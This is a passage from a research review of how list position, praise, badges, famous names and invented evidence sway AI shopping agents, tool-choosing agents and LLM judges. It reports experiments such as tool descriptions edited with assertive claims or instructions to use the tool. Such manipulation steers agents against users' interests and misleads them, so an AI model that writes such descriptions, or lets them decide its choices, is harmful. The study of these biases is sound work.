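Order still affected the agents' choices when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshots with a plain list of the same products in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The effect is therefore not only due to agents reading some parts of a screenshot better than others. The published figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick one of eight identical products about 30% of the time when it is first and 4% when it is last. For GPT-4.1, the rates are 27% and 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would pick the product in third place most often, about 22% of the time, but its result rests on a fifth as many choices, and no other place clearly differed from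 the last.

The preferences also changed with the format. Claude Sonnet 4 had neglected the left column on the page, but in the list it favored the first product far more than any other. A model's habits in one interface are thus a poor guide to its habits in another. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect in either format.

### Looking and choosing

In ACES the agent sees everything at once. In a real shop it may have to open a product's page before it learns the details, and products that it never opens have little chance. The place in the list can then matter twice:

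$$P(\text{bought}) = P(\text{inspected}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{inspected})$$

If an agent opens one listing in 80% of its sessions and an equally good one in 40%, the second will sell half as often, even if the agent compares the listings it opens without bias.

In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) studied the two steps separately. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, and compared the agents with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did. Both were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller for the agents, which tended to skip the middle of the list most, a pattern not seen in people.

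Position affected the models' choices mainly at low reasoning effort. In every model that put items in the middle of the list at a disadvantage, more effort reduced that disadvantage. An agent may therefore be easier to influence when its operator sets it to low effort, which is cheaper and faster. This may also help explain why results from different laboratories disagree, since many experiments ask for a choice with little or no reasoning.

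*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found that most language models had only a low position bias when choosing from randomly ordered lists, while people had a higher one. When a platform sorts a list by popularity, early choices can push an option up the list, and its higher place can then attract more choices. A small initial lead can therefore grow without any difference in quality. This feedback loop was probably much stronger among the people than among the models in this experiment.

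These two studies suggest caution in generalizing from the extreme figures for identical tools. An agent that chooses by order in 86% of cases when the tools are identical may still depend on order less than a human shopper does when the products differ.

### The first offer

Agents may soon buy from other agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market for this, built at Microsoft. A customer's agent searches for, say, a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating. It writes to some of the restaurants, whose own agents reply with offers, and then accepts one offer and pays. An option's place in this market means both its position in the search results and when its offer arrives.

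Bansal and colleagues tested the first kind with three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, regardless of its position in the search results. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the last one listed 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

Every model, however, strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, which won 60 to 100% of the time. In most cases the third offer almost never won. Under some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the first offer had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later ones. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13%, a factor of 4.5.

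The contrast within the same market suggests that this is a different problem from a preference for the top of a list. Bansal and colleagues think the agents accept the first offer that is good enough, without really comparing offers. Once an agent has paid, a better offer that arrives later cannot change its choice. If they are right, the first offer has an advantage because the agent stops looking, and an agent that waited for all three offers might treat them fairly.

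It can be reasonable to stop early, as people do, when further search would take more effort than it is likely to be worth. But these agents were told to find the lowest price among the businesses that met all requirements, and waiting for two more messages takes very little time in a simulation.

The habit may hurt customers. In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Consumer welfare, the value customers received minus what they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more businesses that fit poorly, and that some of these answer first. The longer text may also have confused the models, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

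### Why order matters to a language model

There are three common explanations, two of which concern how language models process text. Most models use causal attention, a design in which each word can draw only on the words before it. The model therefore processes the first listing without using the second, but can use the first when it processes the second. As a result, its internal representations of the two listings differ even when their text is identical.

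Models also need a position encoding, which marks each word's place in the text. Some common encodings tend to weaken the links between words that are far apart. That can favour whatever is closest to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer.

The third explanation is the training data. Search results, bestseller lists and recommendations on the web usually put the best option first. A model trained on such text may learn that people pick the first option.

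Nearly all current language models use causal attention, so it can explain why order matters at all. But it cannot by itself explain why GPT-5.4-mini prefers the first of two tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the second, or why an update changed Gemini's preference from the bottom row to the top. Those differences probably come from training. A bias towards the start of a list, combined with one towards its end, could also explain why Wadi and Ma saw models neglect the middle. None of the experiments with tools or products tests these explanations against each other.

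### Can it be reasonable to follow the order?

Most platforms try to put the most relevant option first, and a shopper who knows this can treat a high place as a sign of quality. In the experiments the order carried no information, but nobody told the agents so. ACES prompts the agent to pick a good product for a typical person, without any hint of how the page is sorted. An agent that trusted the top row may have applied a rule that works well elsewhere.

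This defence works best for tools with identical descriptions, where the agent has to break a tie and the platform's ranking is at least as good a guide as a random choice. It works less well in the shop, where the agent can already see the price, the rating and the number of reviews. A platform that ranks by relevance probably uses much of the same information, so an agent that also favours products placed higher counts it twice. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row was worth as much as a quarter of a star in the rating, which is a lot when most products have between four and five stars.

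The details of these preferences look more like by-products of training than trust in the platform. A sensible reader of a ranked page would expect the best product at the top left. GPT-4.1 fits that expectation, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the right half of the page. Trust in a ranking also wouldn't explain a preference for the second of two tools, since an ordinary ranking puts the better one first.

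It also stops being reasonable for an agent to trust the ranking once places in it are for sale. The agent cannot tell from the order alone whether a product came first because it suits the user or because somebody paid.

### Who can use it

The platform has the most direct control over position and can sell the top row. With most of these agents, a seller who bought it would benefit. Shops usually have to label paid places, and all three models in ACES chose a product less often when it had a "Sponsored" badge. If the effects of place and badge add up, as the conditional logit assumes, a paid move from the bottom row to the top would triple a product's odds with Claude Sonnet 4 even with the badge, double them with GPT-4.1, and raise them almost not at all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the plain list, however, the badge lowered a product's odds with GPT-4.1 so much that a sponsored product in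 first place would do worse than an unlabelled one in last place.

A platform that sells its own products next to those of other companies can also favour its own, without any payment or badge, by listing them in the places that agents prefer. This would be hard to detect from outside, because a rival would see lower sales but no change to its own listing. If the platform could recognise which model was shopping, it could choose a different layout for each. For this reason, Buecheler and colleagues include order among the influences that an audit should measure, although their experiments, like the others, used artificial choices and do not show what any real platform does.

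Tool providers cannot set the order of the list, but they may be able to influence it. Blankenstein and colleagues describe how a typical system first retrieves the tools whose descriptions most resemble the user's request, then shows this shortlist to the agent. If the shortlist keeps the search order, wording a tool's description like a common request improves its place on the list as well as its chance of being included.

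Sellers directly control order only when it depends on how fast they reply. In a market like the one Bansal and colleagues simulated, a restaurant could win more customers by answering a second earlier than by cooking better food or lowering its prices. Its competitors would then have to spend money on speed too, which would not benefit customers. Speed is also more reliable than a good place on a page, because every model in the simulation preferred the first offer, whereas the best place on a page depends on which model visits.

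## Do praise and longer descriptions win?

Providers can write a tool's description even when they can't choose its place in the list. Adding a line of praise is often enough to make a model choose that tool over others that do the same job, as researchers found with most models they tested in 2025 and 2026. Length alone now helps much less than it did. Some models used as judges in 2023 preferred padded answers, but most of those tested in October 2026 rate them lower, although answers with added detail still win.

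Agents seem easier than judges to influence with words. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 judges hardly reacted to a claim that most people preferred one answer, while agents react to a phrase like "world-class". One likely reason is that a judge can read the answer, but an agent sees only what the provider wrote about the tool.

### One edited description

Faghih and colleagues took 658 requests, each with one suitable tool, from a benchmark that tests whether models can call tools correctly. For each request, they added a copy of the tool, edited the copy's description, and let ten models choose, once with each version listed first. A version scores when the model calls it with the right inputs and makes no wrong call to it. A model may call both versions, so the two versions' scores can add up to more than 100%.

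The last column shows how often each edited tool was used correctly, divided by how often the tools it was compared with were used correctly. Those tools have the original description or one of the other edits, including two that mention a famous company or a number of users.

| Edit | Edited tool used correctly | Original used correctly | Ratio against all other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive claim | 81.8% | 7.3% | 4.76 |
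| Several edits at once | 56.3% | 18.3% | 2.84 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 61.8% | 30.5% | 1.07 |
| Usage example | 53.2% | 31.5% | 0.97 |
| Longer text | 48.1% | 39.0% | 0.71 |
| Professional tone | 46.6% | 44.0% | 0.64 |
| Casual tone | 46.5% | 43.9% | 0.64 |

The assertive claim was by far the most effective single edit. In direct comparisons, it also beat the claim of maintenance (77.2% to 15.0%) and the usage example (70.1% to 15.5%).

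Faghih and colleagues tested an edit that combines praise with an instruction to use the tool, and also tested each part separately, on GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. With praise alone, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 79.5% of cases and the original in 18.0%. The figures were 71.5% and 23.6% with the instruction alone, and 78.3% and 10.5% with both. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern at a lower level, with 58.1% for the edited tool and 18.2% for the original when the edit was praise alone. Praise therefore wins without the instruction, and adding the instruction mainly reduces use of the original tool.

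Only a description that combined several edits could compete with the assertive claim, winning 38.3% to 36.8%. But some models seem to have made fewer correct calls with this long description. When it competed with the original, the two versions' shares added up to 74.6%, so the models handled at most 74.6% of requests correctly. With the assertive claim, they handled at least 81.8% correctly. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost no accuracy in a smaller test of the combined edit, so the loss probably came from other models. A provider could therefore win more calls with a description that leads models to handle fewer requests correctly.

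Unlike praise, claims of maintenance and usage examples can be informative. A developer choosing software would want to know whether it is still maintained, and an example may show a model how to call the tool. In this experiment, however, the two versions were the same tool, and nobody checked the claim. The exact wording also mattered more than its meaning would justify. GPT-4.1 chose the version described simply as maintained far more often than the other (75.4% to 15.7%), while Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no preference until the text said "actively maintained".

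Changing the tone of a tool description to professional or casual made almost no difference. This is consistent with the strong effect of tone on judges, because an angry or fearful answer is much further from ordinary writing than a casual tool description is.

The strength of the reaction varied widely among the ten models. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini correctly used the tool with the assertive claim in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. For ToolACE-2-8B, a small open model trained to call tools, the figures were 65.1% and 18.9%. The claim that a tool was maintained led o4-mini to favor it by 83.8% to 1.7%, but had almost no effect on ToolACE-2-8B. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences. One model is little evidence for that, but o4-mini does show that a model can reason before it acts and still be very sensitive to praise. In Wadi and Ma's shopping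 experiments, more reasoning effort reduced the influence of order, so a remedy for one bias may not help with another.

### Praise without information

Wang tried to measure the effect of praise separately from the rest of a sales text. In the main experiment, every description included the same basic statement of what the tool does, such as retrieving the weather forecast for a place. Wang added praise, a verifiable specification, both or neither, and then neutral filler to even out the length. The specification for the weather tool gave the resolution of its forecast grid and how often it updates. The agent received one request and two descriptions and had to call exactly one tool. Every pair appeared in both orders.

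Wang preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Wang developed the analysis on 11 kinds of tool, including email, web search and calendar booking, and held back another three, for running code, analysing data and looking up restaurants, until the analysis was final. Results on held-out tools help guard against findings that depend on the cases a researcher happened to work with.

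The trials used only two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Nano completed 12,760 trials across all 11 development domains, and mini completed 3,480 in three of them. The table shows by how many percentage points each addition raised a tool's share of the choices.

| Added to the description | Nano | Mini | Nano, held-out domains | Mini, held-out domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One superlative | 31.2 | 39.2 | 17.2 | 23.1 |
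| Claimed popularity | 17.8 | 15.9 | – | – |
| Approval of unnamed experts | 6.6 | 24.0 | – | – |
| Promise of happy users | 5.9 | 4.2 | – | – |
| All four kinds of praise | 43.7 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 31.5 |
| Verifiable specification | 28.0 | 39.6 | 27.0 | 22.1 |

Combining all four kinds of praise raised how often nano chose the praised tool from 53% to 96%, and how often mini did from 47% to 90%. Nano's gain ranged from 31 to 61 points across its 11 domains. The effects of each kind of praise alone add up to more than the combined effect, at least partly because a tool that starts near 50% cannot gain much more than 50 points.

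A superlative was the strongest single kind of praise for both models, and it did about as well as the specification. For nano, the specification gained 3.2 points less than the superlative, with a 95% interval from 9.1 less to 2.7 more. An agent can't check either statement when it chooses. A careful buyer would still give the specification more weight, because a provider can be caught publishing a false grid resolution, but nobody can prove that a tool is not world-class. On the held-out domains, the specification kept more of its effect on nano than the superlative did, but the intervals are too wide to tell the two apart.

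Praise can also make up for being listed second. With all four kinds of praise, nano chose the second tool 98% of the time, compared with 76% for a tool in first place with a plain description. The published figures imply that without praise, nano would have chosen the second tool only about 29% of the time. For mini, praise raised that share from about 8% to 82%, close to the 86% for a plain description in first place.

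The evidence for combined praise is stronger than for any single kind. On the held-out domains, no single kind remained significant after Wang corrected for testing several at once. The sample may have been too small, since it could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points. The preregistered rule required at least two single kinds to be significant, so the held-out domains did not confirm the hypothesis about kinds of praise. The results are also provisional, because a script has checked the phrases but two blind raters have yet to confirm that none of them makes a verifiable claim.

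Part of the measured advantage of praise could also be a penalty for filler. The plain descriptions needed more filler to reach the same length, including sentences that say only that the directory lists the tool, and such sentences may make the models less likely to choose the tool. This cannot explain the whole effect, though, since Faghih and colleagues used no filler and also found a strong preference for the praised tool.

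At temperature 0, a slight preference decides every choice, so the large gains don't mean that the models strongly prefer the praised tool. When both tools can do the job, praise doesn't harm users, but the provider of the tool without praise loses most of its calls. Praise can harm users when it leads a model to choose a tool that can't do what they asked, though in Wang's trials this happened only when the tool's limit was a number.

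### Differences between models

Wang's earlier, exploratory experiments included larger models. These experiments compared a neutral description with a full sales text, which was also longer and contained words about capability such as "fastest". Wang had picked domains with large effects, so the figures are better evidence of the differences between models than of the effects in a typical registry.

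| Model | Choices won by the sales text | Choices won by a superlative alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 81% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 48% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the full sales text, but each kind of praise on its own won 50 to 53% of the model's choices, which is no better than chance. In a further test, a description made up of superlatives and promised benefits won 41% of Claude's choices against a structured description of the tool. The same text won at least 96% of the choices made by DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini.

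Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted plain praise but not sales text in general, so something else in the sales text probably influenced its choices. This may have been the length or the words about capability, but no experiment separates the two. The sales text's average win rate of 68% may also understate its effect, because Claude chose the tool listed second in 74% of these trials, which left less room for the text to matter. In the two domains where Claude had little preference for either position, the sales text won 89% of the time.

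These experiments also help answer the objection about temperature. Of the five models in the table, only DeepSeek-V3 and Claude ran at temperature 0. The three OpenAI models ran at their default settings, where a slight preference would produce mixed choices, yet they chose the sales text in 81 to 92% of trials.

A provider cannot assume that adding more sales language will always help. When Wang compared five levels of it, the strongest won 61% of choices across all models, whereas the level just below won 85%. The levels also used different kinds of phrases, so this does not prove that exaggeration caused the drop.

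The effect persisted in longer lists. When one of five tools was promoted, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose it in every trial, wherever it appeared in the list. Claude chose it in 47% of trials, compared with 20% expected by chance.

### Fifty real services

The results are less dramatic for real descriptions. Blankenstein and colleagues asked which features of the 50 services in their experiment predicted how often a model chose each one. They recorded seven features, including the service's age, the length of its description, how closely the description resembled the users' requests, and the number of promotional words such as "efficient" and "robust".

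Promotional words were only weakly correlated with a service's share of the choices. The correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.09 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The length of the name and description was also weakly correlated with that share, at between 0.04 and 0.10. The best predictor was the similarity between the request and the description of the service's specific function, with a correlation of 0.33 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen3, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini.

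This finding and Wang's can both be true. Wang compared pairs of tools that were identical except for praise, so the model often had nothing else to choose by. The 50 services differed in name, function, inputs and wording all at once. Adding praise may help any one of them, even if differences in praise explain little of why some do better than others.

The measure may also miss the relevant kind of praise. It counts "robust" in a technical sentence the same way as a claim to be the best tool in the world, though only the claim resembles the phrases that Wang tested. Providers of weaker services might also praise them more, though nobody has checked, and a simple correlation would then hide a benefit of praise.

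Fifty services are also too few to rule out a considerable effect, since a measured correlation of 0.13 is compatible with true values from about −0.16 to 0.39. The small sample also limits the evidence for similarity. Blankenstein and colleagues tested seven features on three models, and a few of 21 correlations can look significant by chance. Together, the seven features explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices.

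Changing the descriptions directly had clearer effects. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the description of the most popular service in each group with random text, about 42% of Gemini's choices moved to a different service on average. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services moved about 34%. The effect of a description depends on the alternatives, though. In one group the swap reversed the two services' popularity, but in another it changed almost nothing.

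Making a description similar to users' requests may help a provider at least as much as adding praise. All five services in a group could answer every request, so using the users' own words did not make a service more suitable. A provider can choose those words deliberately, but it is still uncertain whether doing so wins more calls, since the study measured a correlation and did not rewrite descriptions to make them more similar.

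### From rewarding length to punishing it

Length was one of the first biases that researchers found in judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested judges with answers lengthened by repeated lists, which GPT-4 resisted but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did not. GPT-4 still tended to favour longer answers of comparable quality, a finding that *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary length in chatbot answers, attributes to Saito and colleagues (2023) and Dubois and colleagues (2024).

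Public rankings of chatbots relied on GPT-4 as a judge, so a developer could move a chatbot up such a ranking by making it write more. Dubois and colleagues therefore introduced length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. Soumik describes this as a correction that evaluators apply after judging, so it fixes the ranking without changing the judge's preference for longer answers.

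Judges have since changed. In the October 2026 tests, Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo lengthen answers without adding new information. In one example, it stretched a three-sentence explanation of the price of a pen to six sentences, with additions such as "interestingly enough". The table shows how often each judge still chose the better answer.

| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
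|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

Padding an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it, which helped the worse answer in one test and the better answer in the other. Padding made all five 2026 judges less likely to choose an answer. With these judges, the better answer lost between 10 and 19 points when it was padded.

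Judges are often right to penalize padding, since most readers would also prefer three sentences to six that say the same thing. But in these pairs, the padded answer competed with one that was deliberately harder to follow. The better answer won almost every time before it was padded, so a judge that rejects it afterward has given more weight to wordiness than to the other answer's unclear writing. Padding may also have made the better answer less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts are right. Finding out how many would require human ratings of the padded pairs.

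Some judges in use today still reward length. Three of the older models that Soumik tested, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred padded answers. Among the typed decision models of 2026, Clef Flash favoured padding slightly, by 5 to 6 points. Filler could help an author who knows that one of these models will judge, but it would usually backfire with the five language models of October 2026.

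### Filler and added detail

Judges treat extra length differently depending on whether it adds information or just words. Soumik cut off the end of 25 complete answers, and all five judges chose the complete version in 88 to 100% of the pairs. These included Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter text when the extra length was mostly filler, so it does not dislike long answers in general.

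The distinction may explain part of the older bias too. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an analysis in which longer answers won mainly because they carried more information. But judges based on GPT-4 also preferred long answers that were wrong. Subramanian's tests of typed decision models suggest that elaborate wrong answers remain a problem in 2026.

For agents, the clearest evidence that detail matters independently of length is Wang's specification, which gained 28 points with nano and 40 with mini although both descriptions were equally long. When Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen descriptions, the longer version won by only 48.1% to 39.0%. Even this modest gain may not come from length, because such a rewrite may add detail as well as filler. In the smaller test of two models, lengthening helped with GPT-4.1 but made no difference with Qwen2.5-7B.

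Adding detail exploits a bias when the detail is false or irrelevant to the request, but not when it is true and relevant. The agents in these experiments could not verify specifications, and the gain from including them gives providers a reason to invent or exaggerate them. Filler helps only with judges that still favour it, and there is no good evidence that it helps with agents.

### Where these preferences may come from

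Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. They often use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. If people choose longer answers more often, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the chatbot may come to prefer them too.

There is good evidence for the early steps of this process. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues (2024) showing that longer answers are overrepresented among those that people prefer, so reward models can learn to favor length. Some of this preference is justified, because certain questions need a long answer. When Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced the training data for length, the reward model relied less on length but also agreed less often with people's choices. On questions where people preferred the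 longer answer, its failure rate more than doubled.

Newer reward models can even be biased against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between a wrong answer and a correct answer to school mathematics problems. The wrong answer had about 184 words, and the correct answer came in a concise version of about 171 words and a verbose one of about 477. A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer equally often in either version.

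The oldest of the five models, built on DeBERTa, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was verbose. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

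They also showed that part of the bias depends on a simple feature inside the reward models. Just before it gives a score, a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for verbose correct answers and for concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that stands for verbosity. They then removed this direction from every answer:

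$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Changing only the models' internal representation reduced the unequal treatment of concise and verbose answers without making the models less accurate on the concise ones. This shows that the scores depended on that representation, but not which training data produced the preference. The selection of training data is a plausible explanation for the opposite biases of the older and newer reward models, but the models also differ in design and size, so its effect has not been isolated.

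The change from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rewards padding, to the judges of 2026, which penalize it, looks like the same development, but this is still conjecture. Lukassen and colleagues say they cannot attribute the differences to the models' training data, because it is not public.

Even less is known about why agents respond to praise. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may reward certain writing styles, which would make some tool descriptions more attractive than others, but they did not test this. Results from the reward models hint at such an effect. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they admitted uncertainty, and adding an expression of doubt to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A model trained with such rewards might learn to favor confident language, including a provider's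 claim to have the best tool.

Ordinary training text could have a similar effect without any human preferences. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with mentions of one language-detection service. The model then chose that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. Exposure can therefore create a preference for a particular tool, but the experiment did not vary how much the text praised it. Researchers could test whether preference training causes the response to praise by giving a model the same pairs of descriptions before and after that training.

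## Do endorsements, citations and famous names win?

A careful buyer would give more weight to somebody else's opinion of a tool than to its provider's, because the provider has an interest in praising it. A model may see such an opinion as a platform's badge on an option, a seller's claim that experts, companies or other customers approve of it, or a citation in a text. Agents often favor all three, and a platform's badge has one of the largest effects. Judges used to favor invented citations too, but those of 2026 penalize them.

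### Badges from the platform

Allouah and colleagues put three kinds of badge on randomly chosen products in their mock shop: "Overall Pick", a sponsored label, and a notice that only a few were left. The table shows how often an agent would choose a product with each badge if it would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time. The last row is calculated from the published amounts, and only Gemini's figure in that row clearly differs from 10%.

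| Badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Pick | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Few left | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The badge is also worth a lot of money. In the conditional logit, it adds an amount $\beta_{\text{badge}}$ to a product's score, and multiplying the price by $m$ lowers the score by $|\beta_{\text{price}}| \ln m$. The two cancel out when

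$$m = e^{\beta_{\text{badge}} / |\beta_{\text{price}}|}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4 this gives $e^{1.060/1.623} \approx 1.92$, so a seller with the "Overall Pick" badge could charge 92% more without losing sales. The figure is 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The badge also helped in the plain text list. It mattered much less when the user asked the agent to put price first.

Trusting a badge can be reasonable. Suppose a platform gives its badge to the best product with probability $a$ and to any other product with probability $b$. Seeing the badge then multiplies the odds that a product is the best by $a/b$. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted as if this ratio were about 2.9, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as if it were 6.7. A real platform's badge might be that informative. In the experiment, the badges were assigned at random, so $a$ equalled $b$, but the agents were not told this.

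The ratio stays high only if sellers cannot fake or buy the badge. Once they can, a poor product is as likely to carry it as a good one, and $a/b$ falls to 1. It can fall below 1 if sellers of weaker products have more reason to get the badge, which may be why the agents slightly penalised sponsored products. The platform also has to be honest, because a platform that sells its own products could name them as its picks.

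An agent also has to know where an endorsement comes from. In the mock shop, a badge is separate from the seller's text, but a tool provider writes the whole description, so any endorsement in it is the provider's own claim.

### Company names and user counts

Faghih and colleagues tested such sentences in their pairs of identical tools. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 as ranges across the names and numbers they used.

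| Claim added to one copy | Correct use of the edited copy | Correct use of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Developed by a famous company | 62–67% | 43–50% |
| Trusted by a famous company | 55–61% | 42–48% |
| Recommended by a famous person | 55–61% | 43–51% |
| Trusted by 10,000 to 10 million users | 57–58% | 45% |
| 1,000 or 10,000 stars on GitHub | 57–59% | 50–51% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because GPT-4.1 often called both copies. When one copy named Google as its developer, GPT-4.1 used only that copy correctly in 32% of cases and only the original in 12%. With a superlative instead of the name, the figures were 63% and 1.5%. Across all ten models, a description with a famous name beat the original by 55.1% to 39.4%, and one with a number beat it by 51.8% to 43.6%. However, the famous name lost to the assertive claim by 13.0% to 78.9%.

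That order is odd, because a registry could check who developed a tool but not whether it is the most effective one.

The size of the number also made little difference to GPT-4.1. Mentioning ten thousand users gave the edited copy a lead of 11.5 points, and mentioning ten million gave it 12.2. A thousandfold increase should have made more difference if the model treated the number as evidence, so it seems to react to the kind of sentence instead.

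Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted to any of these claims. When one copy was described as trusted by Google, the model used each copy correctly in 37.8% of cases. A model that always calls the first tool would also produce an even split, because each copy came first half the time, so this result isn't evidence of scepticism. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always calls the first tool when the two copies are identical. The superlative was strong enough to overcome this effect of order, but the names were not.

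The newest judges hardly react to claims about what most people prefer. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, the prompt claimed that 90% of people prefer the worse answer, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy" and chose the better one. Typed decision models are easier to sway, and unlike GPT-4.1, they respond to the size of the claimed majority. The median model changed 13% of its verdicts when the claimed majority was 60%, and 20% when it was 90%.

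### Popularity helps, scarcity hurts

Shops use many other devices, such as "bestseller" labels and limited offers. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested how well these work on language models. They gave six models from Meta, Anthropic and Mistral a shuffled list of ten invented products and asked for suggestions, 100 times for each version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote one product's description to include the device being tested and paraphrased the other nine so that the edited one would not stand out by its style.

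The table shows the change, in points, in how often a model recommended the edited product. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest model average.

| Device | Coffee machines | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity with other customers | +10 to +20 | +14 to +22 |
| A discount | +10 to +37 | +18 to +22 |
| Approval by an authority | −20 to +15 | −13 to +20 |
| Scarcity | −22 to −14 | −23 to −17 |
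| Exclusivity | −30 to −24 | −46 to −16 |

These averages include only products whose rate changed significantly, often fewer than half of the ten, so the effect on a typical product is smaller. The effect was larger when marketing experts simply added one sentence claiming that a coffee machine was the customers' favourite. The averages rose to between 22 and 42 points, and with every model at least six of the ten machines gained significantly. On average, popularity made up for a rating 0.27 stars lower.

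Advertising a discount on a coffee machine usually did more than halving its price without mentioning the cut. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the advertised discount raised the rate by 37 points, while the lower price raised it by only 1. An agent that sees the price should be able to recognize a bargain without the advertisement. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different machines.

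The results for scarcity agree with those from the mock shop, where the low-stock notice either made no clear difference or lowered sales. Marketers use scarcity because it makes people hurry. One untested explanation for these results is that an agent has no reason to hurry, and a product that is nearly sold out, or reserved for a select few, may be a worse suggestion for an unknown customer.

With real Amazon listings, the effects were weaker and appeared for fewer products. For example, a claim of popularity raised three laptops' shares of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendations from 12%, 2% and 12% to 30%, 13% and 32%. Filandrianos and colleagues point out that real descriptions are longer and already full of sales talk, so adding one more line has less effect.

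### Famous brands

A product's name can also act as an endorsement. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products. One came from a well-known brand such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. When all ten had the same price, rating, reviews and ingredients, the models chose the well-known brand in all 670 trials.

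A slightly higher rating was enough to end this total dominance. At the smallest rating advantage tested, an invented brand won 64% of the time, and Chu and Hou estimate that an advantage of 0.075 stars would make the two brands equally likely to be chosen. Claude chose the slightly better-rated rival least often, 22% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4o-mini and 83% for Gemini. When the famous brand was clearly worse, it won about 3% of the time.

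A famous name therefore breaks ties, as a place at the top of the list does. Preferring the famous name is easier to justify, though, and not clearly a bias, because a person choosing between two identical-looking creams would also take the one with a track record. Still, a new company loses every sale unless its listing shows some difference.

### Invented evidence

The difference does not have to be real. Chu and Hou kept the products' data identical and added sales text to one of the unknown brands. Without any sales text, that brand won about 4% of the time.

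| Text added to the unknown brand | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clinical evidence | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Approval by other customers | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% |

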